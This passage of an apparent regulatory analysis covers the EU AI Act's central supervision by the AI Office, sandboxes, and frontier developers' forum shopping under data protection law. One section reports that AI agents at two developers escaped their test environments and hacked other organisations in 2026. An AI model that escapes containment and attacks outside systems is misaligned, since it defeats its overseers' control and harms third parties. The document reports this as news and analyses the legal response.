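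The AI Office's exclusive role also affects certification. Some high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, may need an outside assessment before sale. Manufacturers of medical devices can choose their own notified body. For systems under the AI Office, however, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body that acts on its behalf. The provider pays the notified body, but the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the work is inadequate.

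The AI Office's new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Most requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, the Office's work on AI systems will mainly concern the Act's prohibitions and its transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content.

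### The EU-level sandbox

The Digital Omnibus also allows the AI Office, under a new Article 57(3a), to open its own sandbox for systems under its exclusive supervision. The AI Office would take the place of the national authority in the sandbox rules, so a participant could expect an exit report and protection from fines, as in a national sandbox.

The sandbox is still only planned. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which became the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission expected it to be operating in 2028, which is at least a year away. Under the adopted law, the AI Office "may" establish the sandbox but does not have to, and there is no deadline. Article 57(15) requires the AI Office to keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should show any change.

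The Commission intended to move three of its contract staff to the sandbox, who could hardly supervise many companies at once. Small and medium-sized firms have priority access over frontier developers, as do small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown that category. This priority fits poorly with the sandbox's main group of systems, which comes from companies that developed their own general-purpose model, because few small firms have done so. The most likely small applicants are European model start-ups and firms that have heavily modified another company's model.

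It is also unclear what a frontier developer would gain from the sandbox. An exit report can speed up a conformity assessment, but an ordinary chat assistant does not need one because it is not usually a high-risk system. Developers can also test a product internally without a sandbox, since the Act exempts most research and testing before a product goes on the market.

Protection from fines could matter more. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the usual maximum fine of 3 percent is €600 million, compared with €150,000 for the small recruitment firm in the earlier example. If the protection outlasts the test, a large developer might enter a sandbox for that reason alone.

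### Six products and their supervisors

The table applies these rules to six cases. The third column gives the sandboxes that clearly admit the product.

| Product | Supervisor | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | AI Office | None |
| Its developer's chat assistant | AI Office | EU-level sandbox, once it opens |
| The same developer's medical device | National authority for medical devices | National |
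| A start-up's recruitment tool, built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority | National |
| A bank's credit scoring system | National financial supervisor | National |
| A system built by a firm that has modified another company's model | AI Office if the modification is large enough, otherwise a national authority | EU-level if the modification is large enough, otherwise national |

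Frontier developers have some choice of sandbox for the medical device, because the exception for regulated products applies even when the same developer built both the device and the model inside it. The developer can take the device to any national sandbox, while the AI Office continues to supervise the model. If frontier developers ever shop for sandboxes, healthcare is a likely place to start, although the device will still need a certificate before it goes on sale.

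If the start-up were sold to the developer of its model, the AI Office would take over supervision of the recruitment tool from the national authority, even if the product stayed the same. This is because recruitment is not among the four exceptions.

The bank stays with its national financial supervisor whether or not it has developed its own general-purpose model. If it uses another company's model or a traditional statistical method, the AI Office has no exclusive power. If it has developed its own general-purpose model, the exception for financial institutions applies.

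The last case depends on how much computing power the firm used. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose a developer trains a frontier model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and an insurer fine-tunes it on its own documents with 3 × 10²² operations. The insurer has used 0.1 percent of the original amount, so it does not become a model provider.

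A start-up could cross the threshold more easily with a smaller model. If the original took 3 × 10²³ operations to train, the start-up would need just over 10²³ to modify it. The start-up would then be the provider of the modified model, and the AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool it built on that model. Firms often do not know how much computing power the original developer used, so the guidelines let them use a third of one of the Commission's fixed thresholds for classifying models instead.

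Germany said in February 2026 that it wanted the one-third test in the Act itself (Council of the European Union, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026), but the Digital Omnibus did not include it. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the law, but they do not bind the courts. The test also lets a firm near the threshold choose its supervisor by training the model slightly more or less. Few firms are likely to do this, because the amount of training affects how well the product works.

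### Could a national sandbox admit a system under the AI Office?

Suppose that in late 2027 the EU-level sandbox has not opened, and a chat assistant's developer wants protection from fines. The developer applies to a national sandbox with a reputation for leniency. The Act does not explicitly forbid the national authority from accepting the application, but whether it may do so is untested.

The Act's text offers some support for admitting these systems to national sandboxes. Article 58 allows any provider of an AI system to apply to any national sandbox, and the definition of a sandbox makes no exception for systems under the AI Office. Article 75(1) reserves "supervision and enforcement" to the AI Office, but one could argue that advising a company on an unfinished product is neither. Because the EU-level sandbox is optional, closing national sandboxes to these systems might leave their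 developers without any sandbox for years, although the Act is supposed to encourage innovation.

The arguments against admission are stronger. Article 57(3a) preserves member states' power to run sandboxes "for AI systems under their supervision", which suggests that other systems do not belong in them. Article 57 also describes the sandbox authority's role as guidance, supervision and support, so the authority must supervise as well as advise. It must be able to suspend a dangerous test, and a national authority without supervisory power over the system would have a doubtful basis for doing so.

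The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The Commission's proposal described the EU-level sandbox as a way to streamline coordination and use resources well. The compromise text on which the member states commented in February 2026 added a sentence saying that the sandbox's scope should be clearly defined to avoid overlap with national sandboxes. Recital 24 of the final regulation keeps that sentence. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear rules, although recitals do not create rules themselves.

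The better reading is therefore that a national sandbox cannot admit a system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. If a court instead allowed a national authority to admit the chat assistant, and the sandbox's protection from fines also bound the AI Office, one lenient country could shield the developer from the only body able to fine it under the Act. That protection would be more valuable than anything an ordinary sandbox can offer, and would give developers a strong reason to shop for a lenient sandbox.

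A developer that wants to talk to national officials has other options. Article 70(8) lets national authorities give guidance outside a sandbox, though this guidance doesn't protect the developer from fines. The developer can also supply its model to an independent customer whose product goes through a national sandbox, as happened with Google's model in Spain. The customer is then the provider of the system, and the exit report covers the customer's product, not the developer's assistant.

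### From the proposal to the law

The Commission published its proposal in November 2025. It argued that a single authority would reduce the risk of conflicting decisions and leave companies with only one regulator to deal with. National authorities were struggling to recruit specialists, whereas the AI Office already evaluated models and could use what it learned from that work when examining the systems built on them.

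The last argument is persuasive. If a chat assistant gives dangerous medical advice, the cause may be the model, the instructions its developer added or a missing filter. An authority that can examine all three is more likely to find the cause than 27 authorities that each see only the finished product.

The promise of one regulator was exaggerated. A frontier developer that sells an assistant and a medical device still has to deal with the AI Office, at least one national authority, and data protection authorities. The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept, because the change transferred powers from 27 countries to the Commission itself. An obvious alternative was to let national authorities keep their powers and require them to act jointly in large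 cases.

The Commission cited only the Digital Services Act in the part of the proposal on lessons from the past. Under that law, the Commission supervises the largest platforms itself, in cooperation with national authorities. It noted that it had already acted against several platforms. This shows that a central supervisor can act, but not that it acts faster or more strictly than national authorities would.

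Data protection is the more relevant comparison because it shows what can happen without a central supervisor. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Many of the largest American technology companies have that establishment in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on their cases, and critics have long accused it of being slow and too lenient. Ahern's warning about AI sandboxes relies partly on this experience. If the AI Act had copied this arrangement, frontier developers could have chosen their lead authority by choosing where to put their European headquarters. The comparison supports central supervision as a way to prevent forum shopping, but it is weaker evidence that central supervision will be strict.

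Member states accepted the AI Office's exclusive power over developers' own systems in principle but narrowed it. The Commission's proposal excluded only regulated products. By February 2026, the compromise text also excluded critical infrastructure. The final law also excludes the systems of police, border and financial bodies and those for the administration of justice. National authorities have their own expertise in each of these fields, some of which are politically sensitive. But the final law extends the AI Office's power to systems and models from the same corporate group, whereas the Commission had proposed covering only those from the same provider.

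Another dispute was about who should define the AI Office's powers. The Commission wanted to specify these powers, including the power to impose fines, later in implementing acts, so it would largely have written the rules for its own investigations. In its comments to the Council of the European Union, Estonia objected that investigative powers, penalties and protections for fundamental rights are essential parts of a law, which only the legislature can decide.

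As Estonia asked, the final law sets out the powers and the companies' rights in the Act itself, in Articles 75a to 75d, and leaves the Commission to settle details such as access to case files. This makes the rules harder to weaken than if the Commission could rewrite them in an implementing act.

Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026 and replaced them on 16 June with the text it had agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records the vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The package also contained later deadlines and a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, so the vote is a poor measure of support for central supervision. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the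 AI Office's new powers began to apply.

### One office instead of 27

Central supervision prevents a developer from choosing a lenient authority, but if the AI Office itself is lenient, its leniency applies in every member state. Germany can restrict a recruitment tool it considers dangerous even if the authority in the provider's home country disagrees. But if a frontier developer built the same tool on its own model, Germany would have to turn to the AI Office.

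A national authority with good reason to suspect an infringement can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of it and reply within four months, stating whether it will act or why it will not. This is stronger than an informal complaint because repeated refusals leave a written record. But four months is a long time for a product with millions of users, and the requesting authority cannot overrule a refusal.

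On paper, the AI Office has powerful tools. Under Article 75a it can:

- demand documents and data sets, and in some cases the source code of a high-risk system
- order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works
- enter and seal business premises, with a national court's permission where national law requires it
- appoint outside experts and auditors
- recover the full cost of its work from companies that broke the rules

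The AI Office can also have a system withdrawn from the market. For a large company, the maximum fine is usually 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but for prohibited practices it is 7 percent or €35 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus extends the usual maximum to any infringement of the Act by an operator under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, even of provisions that are not on the ordinary list of fines. The Act also caps fines for breaching the duties for general-purpose AI models at 3 percent or €15 million.

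A company that refuses to cooperate can also face a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. For the developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €82 million for a month of delay. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalties.

Staffing may limit supervision more than the law does. The Commission estimated that its new tasks would require 53 full-time posts. It could fill 15 with existing staff but needed to hire 38 people because the rest of the AI Office was fully occupied. These posts were to cover complaints, incidents, inspections and the EU-level sandbox for what the Commission called a "vast range" of systems. It expected the extra work to cost about €7.7 million in 2027. The final law excludes more systems than the proposal did, which should reduce the work, but it also adds duties such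 as answering national authorities within four months.

Only five of the 53 posts were for officials, and the other 48 were for contract staff and experts on loan from national governments. Lawmakers seem to have wanted a more permanent workforce, since recital 29 calls for a sufficient number of permanent staff with technical expertise. The law provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but only within the EU's normal budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular number of posts. An office that relies on temporary staff may struggle to keep people who understand frontier models, especially when the companies it supervises can pay them much more.

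An overstretched supervisor can become lenient without intending to. The European Union's final regulation lets the AI Office close an investigation by making commitments offered by the company legally binding. If the commitments are good, users get a remedy years before a court case would have ended. But an office with too few investigators will be tempted to accept weak ones. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, and it must publish the main content of its decisions, so outsiders can see what it accepted. They will have less information when the office never opens an investigation.

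The AI Office is also less independent than the authorities it replaces. Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently and impartially. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. A large fine could conflict with either task. ESMA, which the Commission wanted to supervise crypto firms, is at least a separate agency.

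Central supervision does remove a different kind of pressure, competition between authorities. Unlike the banks in Burns's account, a frontier developer cannot leave the AI Office for another EU authority. It could threaten to delay or withdraw a product in Europe, but it could make the same threat to a national authority. Greenspan would have expected a regulator without rivals to be too cautious, and he may turn out to be right about the AI Office.

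Governments can still lobby for lighter rules in the legislation itself. In the February comments, France proposed raising the threshold for presumed systemic risk tenfold, to 10²⁶ operations, because it considered the existing one out of date. The change would have freed some developers from the heavier duties throughout the EU, whatever the AI Office thought of their models. The final law did not include it. France had to make its case openly to 26 other governments, whereas a lenient national authority could have granted much the same relief by not enforcing the rule.

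## How frontier developers have chosen where to test and whom to answer to

The AI Act gives frontier developers almost no choice of supervisor for their models. European data protection law has given them a choice since 2018, and several of the largest have come under the same national authority. Developers have also decided where to test new models, when to release them in Europe and which government institutes could examine them first. Few of these decisions involved a sandbox, but they are more direct evidence of how frontier developers behave than the record of payment and crypto firms.

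### How a European office brings a lead authority

The lead-authority system under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or "one-stop shop", applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. If a company has no EU establishment, each national authority can investigate and fine it over the data of that country's residents. Once the company has one, the other authorities normally have to pass cross-border cases to the lead authority.

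A company cannot get a lead authority just by naming one. In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the national authorities, issued an opinion on what counts as a main establishment. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*, a company's central office in the EU qualifies only if it decides why and how the company processes personal data and has the power to carry those decisions out. The EDPB warned that the GDPR does not permit forum shopping, and authorities can challenge a company's account of where it takes decisions, as Mondaq reported. But a company can still choose its lead authority by putting the people who decide in the right country, which a frontier developer can do easily.

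A lead authority is valuable to a company even if it is strict. Suppose twelve national authorities each have a 10 percent chance of fining a company. If they decide independently, the company has a 72 percent chance of at least one fine. With a lead authority it faces a single decision, so even if the lead were five times as likely to fine it as each of the twelve, its chance of a fine would be 50 percent. The single fine could be larger, since it would cover users in many countries.

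### OpenAI's move to Dublin

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after a fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. The regulator suspended the ban in April and ordered changes, but kept investigating.

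On 26 January 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened proceedings against OpenAI that could lead to a fine. Twenty days later, the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment and so became its lead authority.

Other authorities then deferred to Ireland. The Dutch authority received a complaint about OpenAI in October 2023 and transferred it to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in April 2024, according to the Commission's decision (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The decision recorded an amicable settlement 19 months after the complaint. The Austrian authority said it would send Ireland a complaint by the privacy group noyb if conciliation failed, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

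The Garante referred only the infringements it considered ongoing to Ireland and kept those it considered finished. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. Its main findings were that OpenAI had not reported the data leak, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, and had no system for checking users' ages.

On 18 March 2026 Rome's court of first instance, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company sets up in the EU while an authority is investigating it, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. The Garante argued that this rule applied only to continuing infringements. The judge answered that an authority would then have to settle what kind of infringement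 had occurred before it knew whether it had the power to decide the case.

### A case without an authority

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the Italian allegations now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), presumes that the Irish authority will take them up, so that the file merely "changes hands". Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can, because a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment, and some of the conduct ended before OpenAI had one. If they are right, the judgment removed the Italian authority from the case without replacing it.

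Christakis and Monga apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment, which about a dozen authorities are investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek gained a recognised establishment a month before the first fine, the authorities would lose all the pending cases they had built. A company could wait to see how serious the investigations were before choosing which authority would handle them. Payment and crypto firms, by contrast, have to choose a home authority before they can use the passport.

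The judgment may not stand. A single judge issued it, other courts need not follow it, and the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court in June 2026, according to PPC Land. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

### How other authorities can overrule the lead

Under the GDPR, the lead authority must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. In 2021 this procedure forced the Irish authority to increase a fine on WhatsApp substantially, to €225 million. Other authorities can also take provisional measures in urgent cases, and they keep cases that affect only their own residents.

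This makes a lenient decision easier to correct than a payment or crypto licence, which other countries' authorities cannot vote to change. But the procedure works best once there is a draft to object to, and a slow investigation may not produce one for years. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish authority over its refusal to investigate a complaint about Meta. PPC Land (2026) reported that the complainant had filed it in May 2018, on the day the GDPR took effect.

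Criticism of the Irish authority for delay is better supported than criticism for leniency. By July 2024 it had imposed about €2.8 billion in fines, more than any other authority in the EU, although it also supervises more of the largest companies. noyb complains that only 0.6 percent of the authority's fines on major companies had been collected, but appeals held up billions of euros, and an authority cannot control how quickly the courts work.

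### What the choice of Ireland shows about motive

OpenAI had an obvious reason to set up in the EU, because it would then answer to one lead authority instead of many. It could have had the same advantage in France or Germany, so this doesn't explain why it chose Ireland.

When OpenAI opened its Dublin office in September 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Ireland "blends a talented workforce with support for innovation and responsible business growth", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office*. "Support for innovation" might mean light regulation, but politicians and companies use the phrase too loosely to be sure. Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had already made Ireland their European base, and Anthropic also serves its European users through an Irish company. Low corporate tax, the English language and a large pool of experienced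 staff could explain all of these choices, even if the data protection authority had no influence on them.

The timing also leaves OpenAI's intentions unclear. OpenAI formed the subsidiary days after the data leak but before the Italian ban, and had probably begun the paperwork before the leak. In December 2023, a month before the Garante opened formal proceedings, it told European users that the Irish company would take over their accounts. But the Italian investigation had by then been running for nine months, and OpenAI must have known that an Irish establishment would help. The Rome court made no finding about its intentions.

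The case therefore shows that a frontier developer will place itself under a single European authority and argue in court that only this authority may punish it, but it does not show that OpenAI wanted a lenient one. Internal records of which other countries OpenAI considered would be much better evidence of its motive, as would its response if the Irish authority became quicker and stricter.

### Testing a model without a sandbox

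Frontier developers have less need to choose an authority before release, because the AI Act's research exemption, in Article 2(8), covers both models and systems until they go on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

The definitions make the exemption broad. In Osborne Clarke's text, a model reaches the market when its developer first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A system goes into service when anyone, including its developer, first uses it in the EU for its intended purpose. A company can therefore train a model in Texas, have its own engineers attack it in London and use it to write software in San Francisco before the Act's duties on released models apply. A lenient sandbox would have no AI Act duties to ease at that stage, so S in the earlier inequality is zero. Other EU law, such as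 the GDPR, can still apply to this work.

### The dispute over the research exemption

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests were among the first uses of the powers the Office gained on 2 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

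Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority because they happened during testing. The wording supports this argument, since the exemption covers "any" testing, including tests that go wrong. The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not obviously help the Commission, because the Act defines such tests as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company meant to run one.

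People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this while the model is still in training. It must also protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on against cyberattacks. If these duties began only at release, a developer could ignore them during the months when a new model is least understood.

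The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the EU market, so it is a weaker defence for a company that was testing a model it had already released there. For an unreleased model, the lawyers' reading fits the text better, though the Commission has a good argument that this reading would defeat part of the Act's purpose.

Neither outcome would give developers a reason to move their tests to another member state. If the lawyers are right, internal testing is exempt in every member state. If the Commission is right, the duties apply to any company that supplies the model to the EU, and the AI Office enforces them wherever the test took place. Official advice before release would then be more valuable, but a developer could not get that advice by bringing the model alone to a sandbox.

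### Releasing later in Europe

Developers can also avoid European supervision for a time by launching elsewhere first. The table gives four examples.

| Product | First release | EU release |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023, US and Britain | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023, US and Britain | May 2024 |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023, US | March 2025 |
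| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024, US and many other countries | February 2025 |

The Irish authority contributed to two of these delays. Google postponed Bard's European launch in June 2023 after the authority said Google had not given it enough information about privacy. A year later, Meta put off launching its assistant after the authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. These interventions make it unlikely that companies chose the authority purely for its leniency.

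Meta has also withheld models altogether. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2 that September denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use the multimodal versions, and the licence for Llama 4 did the same in April 2025.

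All of these decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so they are mainly evidence about data protection and companies' uncertainty over future rules. Companies were also choosing between the EU and the rest of the world. A company that holds back a product from the EU loses customers in Germany as well as in Malta, and it cannot avoid that loss by choosing a lenient member state. The four products in the table all arrived within a year and a half, which suggests that the European market was worth the cost of complying.

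A release elsewhere can also serve as a test. OpenAI told the Rome court that it had launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" to collect feedback from a varied group of users. That test reached millions of people within weeks, without the customer limit or exit plan that the FCA requires. A developer that can test this way has little use for a sandbox that would let it try a chatbot on a few hundred people.

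### Government institutes and sandboxes abroad

Some developers have volunteered for government testing. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, before the AI Office could demand access to models.

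The American and British institutes had specialists in biological and cyber risks, and some of what governments know about those risks is secret. The institutes also had no power to fine a developer or block a release. Developers may have valued the expertise, the lack of power or both, and the agreements do not show which. The tests have no formal status under the AI Act, but a developer could use the results as evidence when it assesses a model's risks.

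Several places outside the EU run or plan AI sandboxes. Since 2024, Utah has offered companies agreements that can reduce penalties under state law while they test a product. One of the first went to ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers. A Texas law in force since January 2026 allows tests of up to 36 months without some state licences and rules. Britain has sandboxes for AI in finance and in medical devices, and its government proposed a broader "AI Growth Lab" in October 2025. None of these has legal effect under the AI Act, so a company that completed a test in Utah would face the same EU requirements as one that had not, and r in the earlier inequality is zero.

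It is unclear whether any frontier developer has entered the American or British schemes under its own name. In the EU, none was among the 12 providers in the first round of Spain's AI sandbox, and few other national AI sandboxes have had time to admit anyone.

Singapore is a clearer case. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that joined its Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox in October 2023. Despite the name, it was a joint project to develop common ways of testing large language models, and it did not exempt participants from any law. Singapore had no general AI statute to exempt them from, so these developers cannot have joined to escape one.
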